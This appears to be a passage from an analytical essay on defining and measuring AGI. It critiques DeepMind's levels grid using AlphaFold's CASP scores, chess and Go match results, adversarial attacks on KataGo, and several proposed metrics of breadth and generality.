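The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general". If DeepMind renamed its General column "as broad as a person", the charge would no longer apply, and every rating would stay the same. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that names matter when they describe the goal of a whole field. Researchers who think people are general may set out to imitate people, an aim the team considers far too limited.

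### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

The claim that some definitions are not feasible relies partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no algorithm is best at everything, and that a system outperforms others by suiting the problems it faces.

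A small prediction problem shows the same effect. A forecaster records three days as wet or dry and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day records, and every prediction rule, including "same as yesterday" and "opposite of yesterday", is right for 8 of them. The rules therefore do equally well if every record is equally likely. But in a place where the weather repeats itself three days out of four, "same as yesterday" is right 75% of the time and "opposite of yesterday" only 25%.

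The theorem is therefore a weak objection to the grid, which counts only tasks that people do and value. These are a tiny and very unusual selection from all possible problems, and the theorem does not rule out one system outperforming people at all of them. Chollet, who also cites the theorem, points out that its assumption that all problems have equal weight does not fit the tasks that matter in our universe.

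Even a measure that covers all computable tasks can avoid the theorem by weighting them unequally. Legg and Hutter's score for a system π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where V is how well the system does in environment μ and K is the length of the shortest program that simulates μ. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score, although no computer could run it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, accept that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. They add that AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the set gets broader, provided it has the same training data. Like Chollet, they say the fair comparison is between learning algorithms, so a trained network is the wrong thing to set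 beside AIXI.

### Why specialists might win anyway

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a system with finite energy has almost none left for each task if it spreads that energy over infinitely many. But the grid has a finite set of tasks, and they overlap. A system that has learned to read English for one task can use that ability for hundreds of others. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that training on related tasks can help, but warn that tasks can also compete for the same parts of a network and make it worse at each, a problem called negative transfer. Only contests between specialists and generalists can show which effect is larger.

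Their main example is AlphaFold, which they say made dramatic gains because its designers tailored the data and the network to one scientific problem. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would fold proteins as well. They welcome specialization because they think AI is most useful where people are weak, and they want developers to build the best specialists they can and connect them where necessary. They expect a system that concentrates on proteins to keep its advantage, even if more computing power reduces how much its designers need to know about proteins.

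They allow one exception, for a system that contains specialised parts and sends each question to the right one. Many large language models already work roughly this way. This exception weakens their position considerably, because the grid rates what a system can do regardless of how it does it. A single system with a protein module as good as AlphaFold and a separate laundry module would be one broad system on the grid, even if each module were a specialist.

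### General or universal

Hassabis replied publicly to LeCun's view in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI foundation models come close to this. He also found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

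Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they are confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses it, means being able to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They say people can do neither, because even if the brain could in principle carry out any computation, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

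Neither standard would be much use to a grader. Hassabis's allows unlimited time, so it could count an extremely slow learner as general. If the standard is all possible problems, a person and AlphaFold both handle a share so close to zero that it hardly separates them. Graders need to limit both the tasks and the resources a system can use. Chollet limits the tasks to those within human experience because he thinks people can't meaningfully assess any other scope. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that this is still too vague, since there is no standard distribution of human tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of resources. The objection is sound, but a tester can meet it by publishing their choices on all three.

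### Speed, efficiency and the grid

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They consider Chollet's definition the closest to theirs, but reject his view that progress should be benchmarked against people.

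Measuring speed does not get rid of the endless list of tasks for which the paper faults OpenAI. Testers would still have to choose which new tasks to time and decide how well the system must do them. The proposal excludes useless tasks but does not define "utility". Its scope also varies, since the abstract mentions only important things that people can do, while the formal definition covers any task.

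A system can also learn quickly without being efficient in Chollet's sense. AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish within hours, but it did so by playing itself over and over on thousands of chips, the kind of unlimited practice that Chollet counts against a system. Goldfeder and colleagues regard self-play as a good way to get past human performance. Their stated metric is speed, though they also mention efficiency under realistic resource limits, so a tester could count chips and games too.

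The people who built AlphaFold score higher than AlphaFold on either measure, because AlphaFold cannot adapt to a new task by itself. An AI system that could build a specialist as good as AlphaFold for each new problem, without help, would come close to an SAI.

The grid's General column includes learning new skills among its metacognitive tasks, but treats it as one ability among many. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks test learning, and a system fails all 5 but matches the median skilled adult on 60 others that it practised in training. If a simple majority is enough and no task is compulsory, the system counts as a Competent AGI. Chollet would give it almost no credit for those 60 tasks if its developers had prepared it for each one. A new system that learned very quickly but had not yet been taught much would get a low rating on the grid, which would rise only with further training.

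## What "superhuman" measures when a system does one task

Morris and colleagues define superhuman performance as outperforming 100% of humans, for both specialist and general systems. Their three examples, AlphaFold, AlphaZero and Stockfish, are all specialists. The definition suggests that each program has been compared with people. Board games allow that comparison, although some of the evidence is indirect. Researchers instead judged AlphaFold by comparing its predictions with laboratory measurements.

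### How CASP scored AlphaFold 2

Scientists set up CASP, the blind test that AlphaFold 2 entered in 2020, because they could not trust some of the successes reported in the early 1990s. A few groups may have already known the shapes of the proteins they claimed to predict. In CASP, independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing who made which prediction (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*). Lupas and colleagues were among the assessors in 2020.

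The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A computer lays the predicted chain over the experimental one as closely as it can, then checks one particular carbon atom in each amino acid. If P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on, then

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction with 60% of its atoms within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 85. Very roughly, a score of 20 means a random shape, 50 means the chain follows the right overall path, and scores above 80 mean most details are increasingly correct. Lupas and colleagues consider a model that scores above 95 as accurate as one built from experimental data.

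AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the second-best models scored below 60. Jumper and colleagues also tested it on 3,144 protein chains published after its training data ended. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, higher than the 0.96 at CASP14, partly because they scored whole chains, in which a small mistake in how two parts fit together moves many atoms.

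Lupas and colleagues also had a more practical test. They had collected X-ray data on a protein from a microbe's cell membrane but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, because they lacked the good approximate shape needed to decode the data. They entered the protein in CASP14 after another assessor remarked that the leading group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. AlphaFold 2's prediction scored about 80 and was good enough to decode the data. The next best models scored about 55, and their local errors made them poor starting points.

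### Which scientists AlphaFold outperformed

These results are strong evidence that AlphaFold 2 is accurate, but none of them is a percentile. CASP has no sample of skilled adults to compare it with, because nobody predicts structures without software. The closest it comes is separating automatic servers from human groups. According to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, servers must submit predictions within 72 hours without human help, while human groups get two weeks for most proteins and can see the servers' predictions first. But the human groups are scientists working with programs, and DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 as a human group.

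By the 2000s, human judgement was already adding less to protein structure prediction. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) reported in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that the servers' models were approaching the accuracy of the human teams' models. For the membrane protein at CASP14, 12 of the 20 highest-ranking entries came from one public server run by the Chinese company Tencent, some with minor changes.

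Morris and colleagues say that AlphaFold predicts structures "above the level of the world's top scientists". How much this claim means depends on what tools the scientists may use. If they work without software, the programs of 2018 were already superhuman, and much weaker programs probably were too. In the first CASP, in 1994, even teams with computers produced essentially random models of proteins that had no known relatives, whereas the best models of 2018 scored over 60 on hard proteins. Level 5 would then include both AlphaFold 2 and programs that it beat by a wide margin. Morris and colleagues probably mean a comparison with expert teams using the best software of the day, and AlphaFold 2 was well ahead of all of those teams in 2020.

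That second baseline changed because the expert teams started using AlphaFold. At the next CASP, in 2022, the organisers' comparison included AlphaFold 2's version for complexes of several proteins, run without expert adjustments. *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server* reports that it ranked 31st, with a score of 12.3 against 35.4 for the winning group. The best automatic server came fourth. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that in 2024 the leading groups still beat AlphaFold's default predictions of complexes by a significant margin. They chose better input data, worked with parts of sequences and generated very large numbers of models to select from. Even they predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy.

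Experts have much less to add to AlphaFold's predictions for single proteins, the task on which the grid rates it. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that predictors got the overall fold of every protein in the 2024 round right. Groups that used AlphaFold did better than groups that did not, and customised input data was associated with a further small improvement. Whether AlphaFold alone is superhuman therefore depends on whether its human competitors may use AlphaFold. In discussing self-driving cars, Morris and colleagues say they would prefer to compare the car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, a structure predictor should be compared with scientists who have AlphaFold, and AlphaFold on its default settings does worse than those scientists on complexes.

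### Where the predictions and the answer key go wrong

Yuan and colleagues also describe what the programs still get wrong. One of the hardest targets in 2024 was a shortened piece of a bird virus protein. Most groups predicted that one end would stick out as a long helix, but in the experimental structure it folds back and joins a sheet. Cutting the protein probably changed its shape, and earlier studies had found that AlphaFold 2's predictions change too little when a protein is cut or mutated. Programs also have trouble with irregular stretches and with parts that take their final shape only when they touch another molecule. AlphaFold 2's task did not include predicting how a protein moves or how it reaches its final shape.

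When a prediction and an experimental structure disagree, sometimes the experimental structure may be the one that is wrong. Yuan and colleagues found that predictions tended to agree less with experimental structures that broke more of the known rules of chemistry. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) is a technique for working out a protein's shape from the magnetic signals of its atoms. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes three CASP14 proteins for which researchers could check predictions against the NMR measurements. For two of them, AlphaFold 2's prediction fitted the measurements at least as well as the laboratory's own structure did. For the third, a flexible protein, it fitted less well. Researchers also used the prediction for one of the first two proteins to reanalyse its measurements and produce a revised experimental structure.

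GDT measures how closely a prediction matches the laboratory's structure, so a prediction more accurate than that structure loses points. The score therefore can't show that AlphaFold outperforms the experimenters. Assessors would have to compare both structures with the raw measurements, which researchers have done for very few proteins.

### Match results in chess and Go

In board games, people and programs do the same task, and the result of a match shows who did it better. Elo ratings turn results into a scale. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the player's expected share of the points is

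E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The same formula can convert a match score into an estimated lead. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, a score of 58%, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 points. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol corresponds to about 240 points. These estimates are very rough because the matches were so short. A player as strong as Lee would win at least four out of five games against him about 19% of the time.

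Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue and AlphaGo at Level 4, and Stockfish and AlphaZero at Level 5, without explaining the difference. The most likely reason is the margin of victory, since both Level 4 programs lost at least one game to the champion they defeated. But the Level 5 definition, "outperforms 100% of humans", doesn't include a margin. Deep Blue met it in 1997 if it means beating the best player in a match, but hardly any program could meet it if it means winning every game, because good chess players often draw.

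The evidence for the two Level 5 programs is less direct than for the Level 4 programs. DeepMind tested AlphaZero at chess against Stockfish, not against people. AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100, a lead of about 100 Elo points over a program that was far stronger than any person. Nobody doubts that AlphaZero would beat a human champion, but that conclusion depends on assuming that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. Elo ratings depend on the same assumption, and researchers have found an exception to it in Go.

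### How a very weak program beat KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that learns by playing itself, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to defeat it when it was the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could not see KataGo's internal parameters, but it could use KataGo's network to see what move KataGo would make in any position. During training, the adversary faced gradually stronger versions of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.

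The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early. In Go, the game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, territory containing a few stray enemy stones did not count. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

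A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, exploits a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unmodified program examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment.

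The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo. KataGo is stronger than the top professionals, who are stronger than amateurs. If each player has a single rating, the ratings cannot match all four results.

A person can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He won even after giving the program nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten several top Go programs the same way.

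### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trap was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, and it began winning again, taking 47% of its games with a slightly different version of the trap.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three kinds of defence. The first was the developer's own, which by then had continued for longer and included more positions. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary, then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant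 parts of the board directly. The new program was weaker than KataGo, but won two of its three games against professionals.

| Defended program | Positions it examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91%, with a new trick |
| Developer's training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Developer's training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
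| Nine-round arms race, against its final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race, against a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The new attack led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and KataGo then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. All the other attacks in the table used some version of the ring. The defences had some effect. The newly trained adversary won only 4% of its games against the arms-race program when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. Training against a known attack was also effective and took little computing power. But the researchers found a new attack each time, usually with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the program, and a human expert could carry out some of these attacks by hand.

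Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. A program that trains only against itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its misjudgment of rings. Beginners can learn to avoid the trap in a few minutes, because someone can explain it to them.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

KataGo is still superhuman against ordinary opponents. Its average strength is very high, but its worst-case strength is poor. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar uses two scores to distinguish average from worst-case performance. The first is the average result over all the tasks a system may meet. The second is the highest result that the system reaches on at least a share 1 − δ of those tasks, where δ is the share of tasks on which a tester is willing to ignore failure.

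Suppose a Go program wins from 998 of 1,000 equally common kinds of position and loses from the other 2. Its average score is 0.998. A tester can also ignore a small share of the worst positions and report the lowest score among the rest. That score is 1 if the tester ignores the worst 1% of positions, but 0 if the tester ignores only the worst 0.1%, because one of the two losing kinds remains. The average also assumes that positions come up as often as they do in normal play. An opponent who can steer nine games out of ten into a losing kind of position will beat the same program about 90% of the time.

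The grid can't record this weakness for a specialist, so Level 5 means something different for it than for a general system. A general system has to reach a given level on most tasks, so testers who included its weak spots in the task set would lower its rating. KataGo does only one task, so its failures against the ring are hidden in a single overall result. If graders divided Go into 100 kinds of position and applied the rule for general systems, they would see the failures, but KataGo would still pass because it reaches the level on most kinds.

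KataGo lost nine games out of ten to Pelrine, so it does not outperform 100% of humans in the plain sense of those words. Defenders of the Level 5 label could reply that the contest was unfair, because nobody can freeze a human champion and train an opponent against the copy for months. Such training might also find tricks that work on people, so the result is not good evidence that people are generally more robust than KataGo. But a human champion who fell for a trick once would watch for it in the next game, while KataGo kept losing in the same way.

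Although AlphaFold has no opponent looking for its weak spots, a biologist can run into one by accident, for example by asking about a shortened or mutated protein of the kind that misled most groups in 2024. Averages also hide weak predictions. AlphaFold 2's median GDT at CASP14 was 92.4, but *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports an average of 88, plus or minus 10, over 96 targets, so a minority of weaker predictions probably pulled the average down. Jumper and colleagues' error figures also exclude the worst-fitting 5% of each protein.

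AlphaFold 2 gives users better warning of its errors than KataGo, which estimated a high chance of winning until almost the end of games it was losing. Across 10,795 protein chains, AlphaFold 2's estimates of its own reliability matched its real accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76, so users can often tell when a prediction is unreliable. However, choosing the best of several predicted models was still a weakness for most groups in 2024.

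### The calculator and DALL-E 2

Every row of the grid except Level 0 has a cut-off based on performance against skilled people. Level 0 is for systems that are not AI, so a pocket calculator sits there even though it beats everyone at arithmetic. A neural network that learned to add but got one sum in a thousand wrong would count as AI and could probably enter the grid at Level 4 or 5, above a calculator that makes no mistakes.

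The second case is DALL-E 2, which Morris and colleagues rate as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But their rule is to compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill. Suppose 50 of 1,000 adults have trained in drawing, and the program beats all 950 untrained adults and 25 of the trained ones. It then beats 97.5% of all adults, which would make it Expert, but only 50% of trained adults, which would make it Competent.

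The rating can be defended because Morris and colleagues set a low bar for "skill" in their example of English writing, where the baseline is everyone who is literate and fluent. If drawing works the same way, the baseline includes nearly every adult who can hold a pencil, and "most people" is the right comparison. But in chess, the same low bar would include everyone who knows the rules, and a decent club player would be an Expert. In protein prediction, it would include hardly anyone. The grid doesn't specify the baseline for each task, so the rater has to choose it, and a specialist's level depends heavily on that choice.

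Morris and colleagues say the placements are only approximate until a standard benchmark exists, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a particular program is one row too high or too low. They also designed the grid for systems on the path to AGI, which may be reason enough to leave calculators out. But a future benchmark does not resolve the harder cases, because nobody can build it without first deciding who the skilled people are, what tools they may use, and whether a system's worst results count.

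### What a human baseline for a specialist would need

A test of protein structure prediction would have to compare the system with teams of scientists, rather than with the sample of educated adults in DeepMind's 2026 plan. Its rules would have to set the time limit and the software allowed. The fairest test would probably report two results, one against teams that use only older programs and one against teams that also have the system under test. AlphaFold 2 would do extremely well against the first group. The second result would show whether experts still add anything to the system's predictions, which matters more to a laboratory deciding whether to employ them.

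The test proteins should include a random sample of those biologists study and a separate set that testers choose because they expect the system to fail on them. Each set needs its own score. In games, testers would need to let people study the program's past games and prepare against it, as professional players do for their opponents.

The number of people tested also limits what a result can show. If a system beats all n people in a random sample of skilled adults, a tester can be 95% confident only that the share of skilled adults who could beat it is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is about 3% for 100 people, and it takes 299 people to bring it down to 1%, the cut-off for Level 4. CASP's 125 human groups in 2024 would be too few, even if they were a random sample. No sample can show that a system outperforms 100% of humans, as Level 5 requires. Chess and Go organisations rank their players,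 so a program can play the few people at the top. Protein prediction has no ranking of individual scientists, but CASP attracts many of the leading teams, and a program that beat all of them under agreed rules would have a reasonable claim to Level 5.

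## Whether breadth can be defined without performance

Depth and breadth could be independent in two senses. They are independent by definition if a tester can say how broad a system is without deciding how well it has to do each task. They are independent in practice if knowing how deep real systems are doesn't help anyone guess how broad they are. Height and weight, for example, are independent by definition because a doctor can measure one without the other, but they are not independent in practice because taller people tend to be heavier. A reader can check the first kind of independence from the definitions alone, but checking the second takes test results from many systems.

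Morris and colleagues define generality using a "target performance threshold", so the grid's two scales are not independent. A system's breadth depends on the threshold, much as an exam's pass rate depends on the pass mark. The remaining questions are how much breadth depends on the threshold and whether another definition could do without one.

### Breadth at different thresholds

Let qᵢ be a system's score on task i, and let wᵢ be the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to 1. The system's breadth at threshold t is

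G(t) = Σ wᵢ · [qᵢ ≥ t]

where [qᵢ ≥ t] is 1 if the system reaches the threshold on task i and 0 if it does not. With equal weights, this is the share S(c) that decides a general rating on the grid, except that t can now take any value.

Raising t can remove tasks from the sum but cannot add any, so G(t) either stays the same or falls. A general rating at one level therefore implies a general rating at every lower level. A system that reaches the 90th percentile on 80% of the tasks also reaches the 50th percentile on at least 80% of them, so every Expert AGI is also a Competent AGI.

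But the order of two systems can change as t rises. Suppose there are ten tasks of equal weight, scored as percentiles among skilled adults. System A is a specialist, B is decent at nearly everything, and C is excellent at four tasks and poor at the other six.

| System | Scores | G(50) | G(90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 on one task, 0 on the other nine | 10% | 10% |
| B | 60 on nine tasks, 20 on A's task | 90% | 0% |
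| C | 99 on four tasks, 10 on six, including A's task | 40% | 40% |

B is the broadest of the three at the 50th percentile and the narrowest at the 90th, so the claim that B is more general than C is incomplete without a performance threshold.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends plotting G(t) as a curve, called a performance profile, to compare programs that learn by trial and error. If one system's curve is never below another's and is above it somewhere, that system "stochastically dominates" the other and is at least as broad at every threshold. The paper reports that this rarely happens when a benchmark has many tasks, because the curves usually cross. On a set of Atari games, for example, the program IQN looked better than Rainbow at thresholds of twice the human score or more, and worse at lower ones. In the earlier example, no system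 dominates another. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) plots the same kind of curve for 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks, but measures each score against the best result on record instead of a human one.

Atari games also provide a clear example of two strong programs swapping ranks. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) compared their program of the same name with MuZero on 57 games, using a scale on which random play scores 0% and a standard human benchmark scores 100%.

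| | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Games above the human benchmark | 57 | 51 |
| Median score | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Mean score | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Mean score, counting anything above 100% as 100% | 100% | 90% |

MuZero scored 27,469% of the human benchmark on Beam Rider but did no better than random play on Venture. Agent57 is broader at a threshold of 100%, but at 1,933% it passes about half the games and MuZero passes more than half. Judging by the other percentiles that Badia and colleagues report, MuZero seems to overtake Agent57 somewhere between 6 and 11 times the human benchmark. They prefer the capped mean as a measure of general ability, which amounts to deciding that thresholds above 100% do not matter. These results are for learning programs that practise each game separately, not for a single trained network that plays them all.

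If a tester removes the threshold by setting it to zero, A, B and C all have a breadth of 100%, and so does a program that gives random answers. Counting the tasks whose inputs a system can accept has the same flaw, because a program that replied to every message with the same sentence would be as broad as the best chatbot.

Averaging over all thresholds doesn't help either. It removes the threshold, but the area under the curve G(t) is the system's mean score (10 for A, 56 for B and 45.6 for C), so the measure consists entirely of performance. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) begin with this definition, taking generality to be a model's expected performance over a range of tasks. They then point out that two models can have the same mean although one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest.

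### The task-counting problem

Breadth also depends on how testers divide up the tasks. Suppose A's one strong task is chess, and the testers count chess at five time limits as five tasks. The set grows from 10 tasks to 14, and each system gets its old chess score on all five chess tasks.

| System | G(50), 10 tasks | G(50), 14 tasks | G(90), 10 tasks | G(90), 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 36% | 10% | 36% |
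| B | 90% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 40% | 29% | 40% | 29% |

A overtakes C at the 50th percentile and becomes the broadest of the three at the 90th, although no system's abilities have changed. Splitting chess raised its weight from 10% to 36%.

*The Relativity of AGI* concludes from this kind of dependence that nobody can call a system generally intelligent without specifying which tasks it will face and how often. It also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can take the status away. A rating based on a share of tasks is less sensitive to small changes. Moving 2% of the weight from some tasks to others can change G(t) by at most 2 percentage points, which affects the rating only if the system is already close to the cut-off. But dividing one task into five moved about 26% of the weight, which is enough to change many ratings.

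Real benchmarks have the same problem. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives the example of GLUE, a collection of language tests in which CoLA and SST-2 are widely thought to be similar. Adding many near-copies of one test unfairly favours models that already do well on it. The paper proposes that similar tasks share weight. If the five kinds of chess shared the original 10%, each would get 2%, and the breadths of A, B and C would return to 10%, 90% and 40% at the 50th percentile.

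Sharing weight is harder when tasks are similar but not identical. Suppose one task is unlike the others, and three more are close to one another. It seems fair to give the lone task half the weight and the group the other half. If the three are equally similar, each should get 1/6. But if two are almost identical and the third is slightly different, the group's half should be split evenly between the pair and the third task, which gives the two 1/8 each and the third 1/4. Since all three tasks can be arbitrarily close together, a tiny change in how similar they are could move a task's weight from 1/6 to 1/4. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore require only that adding a near-copy have almost no effect on the weights of very different tasks. The tasks close to the copy may divide their weight more freely.

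The method needs a distance between every pair of tasks and leaves the choice of distance to whoever runs the benchmark. That person must decide whether fast chess is nearly the same task as slow chess or about as different from it as draughts is. Using a distance is more systematic than counting tasks, because one rule applies to every task, but the measured breadth still depends on the choice of distance as well as on the system.

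An earlier method, Nash averaging, calculates the weights from the results themselves. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) treats testing as a game between one player who chooses systems and another who chooses tasks. A task's weight is how often the second player would choose it if both played as well as possible. Adding exact copies of a task then makes no difference, so testers can include as many tasks as they like. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that overlap now matters for language models too, because people test them on a wide variety of prompts.

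*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a method that ignores copies of tasks leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. This is a serious objection when grading generality, because a tester may have good reason to care more about reading contracts than about solving crosswords, and Nash averaging could give contracts little or no weight. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* concedes that the method takes control away from the user, who may reasonably disagree with the weights it produces.

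The list of tasks also has no natural end, because people can combine tasks. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of solving a mathematics equation through poetry in Latin. Ten subjects, ten forms and ten languages make 1,000 combinations, and three more sets of ten options make a million. Burden points out that the number of tests needed for a given level of coverage therefore grows exponentially. Results also depend on which cases a tester includes within a task. A maze-solving program could solve 80% of the mazes in a test because it is good at mazes or because most of them were easy.

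A rule based on the worst result is unaffected by duplicate tests. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) scores a system by its worst result in each family of tests, such as reasoning, planning and tool use, and gives it a level only if it reaches a threshold in every family. In the example, the lowest scores of A, B and C are 0, 20 and 10 whether chess counts as one task or five. However, one badly designed test can lower a system's level, and somebody still has to choose the families. The definition also relies on performance thresholds, so it solves the counting problem without separating breadth from performance.

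### Generality as evenness across difficulty

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues try to measure generality separately from how much a system can do. They begin with two imaginary agents that answer the same six groups of four questions and have the same average score, 0.625. The first gets some questions right in every group, while the second fails two groups completely. The first looks more general because its scores vary less from group to group. But when they sort the same questions into four subjects, they find that the first agent failed every question in one subject, so its apparent generality came from how the questions were grouped.

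They then sort the questions by difficulty. The steady agent gets the easy questions right and fails mainly the hard ones, while the patchy agent is about equally unreliable at every level. They define a fully general agent as one that solves all problems up to some level of difficulty, where difficulty reflects the resources needed to solve a problem, so the steady agent comes closer to being fully general.

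Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that an agent solves. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define

capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

generality: Γ = 1/S

Capability is the area under the curve ψ(h). M is larger when the agent's successes are on harder problems. For a given capability, M is smallest and the spread is zero when the agent solves every problem up to one difficulty and none beyond it.

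| What the agent solves | Capability | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | Infinite |
| Everything up to difficulty 8 | 8 | 32 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the problems at each difficulty up to 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Only problems of difficulty 6 to 10 | 4 | 32 | 6.9 | 0.14 |

Either capability or generality can change while the other stays the same, so the two are independent by definition, unlike G(t) and performance. The measures also identify specialists. In a test that asked 48 people and 12 computer programs to work out letters in a series, two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed their pattern but failed simple series that followed other patterns.

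This separation has a drawback. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which proposed an earlier version of the measure, notes that an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 2 has the same infinite generality as one that is perfect up to difficulty 5. Under the 2021 formula, an agent that solves nothing also has infinite generality, because its spread is zero. Generality in this sense describes how evenly an agent's abilities fill the range below its limit, so finding out how many things an agent can do also requires looking at its capability.

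Capability also differs from depth on DeepMind's grid. Suppose a specialist solves one problem in a thousand at every difficulty from 0 to 10, all in its own field and all better than any person could. Its capability is 0.01, close to the 0 of a program that solves nothing. AlphaFold would probably score similarly on a broad set of problems, so a superhuman specialist would not stand out on this pair of measures, just as it does not in the ability profiles.

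The method also needs one scale of difficulty for every problem. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species from measurements of their petals and sepals. They first rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species. On that scale, a variety of decision tree was the most general program and a neural network was the most capable. When they instead measured difficulty by how many yes-or-no questions it took to classify the flower, two other kinds of program ranked first. The choice of scale probably matters even more for tasks less alike than sorting 150 flowers, such as evaluating a chess position and writing a condolence letter. The team suggests that a universal measure of difficulty may be possible but does not offer one that works for every task.

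When problems have no obvious intrinsic difficulty, testers can estimate it from how many other systems fail them. That estimate depends on which systems took the test, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues set out to avoid. The counting problem also remains, though it is smaller. Adding questions at every difficulty in the same proportions changes nothing, but copying only the questions that one agent can solve still raises the share it solves at that difficulty. Testers still need a standard for whether an answer is good enough to count as a success.

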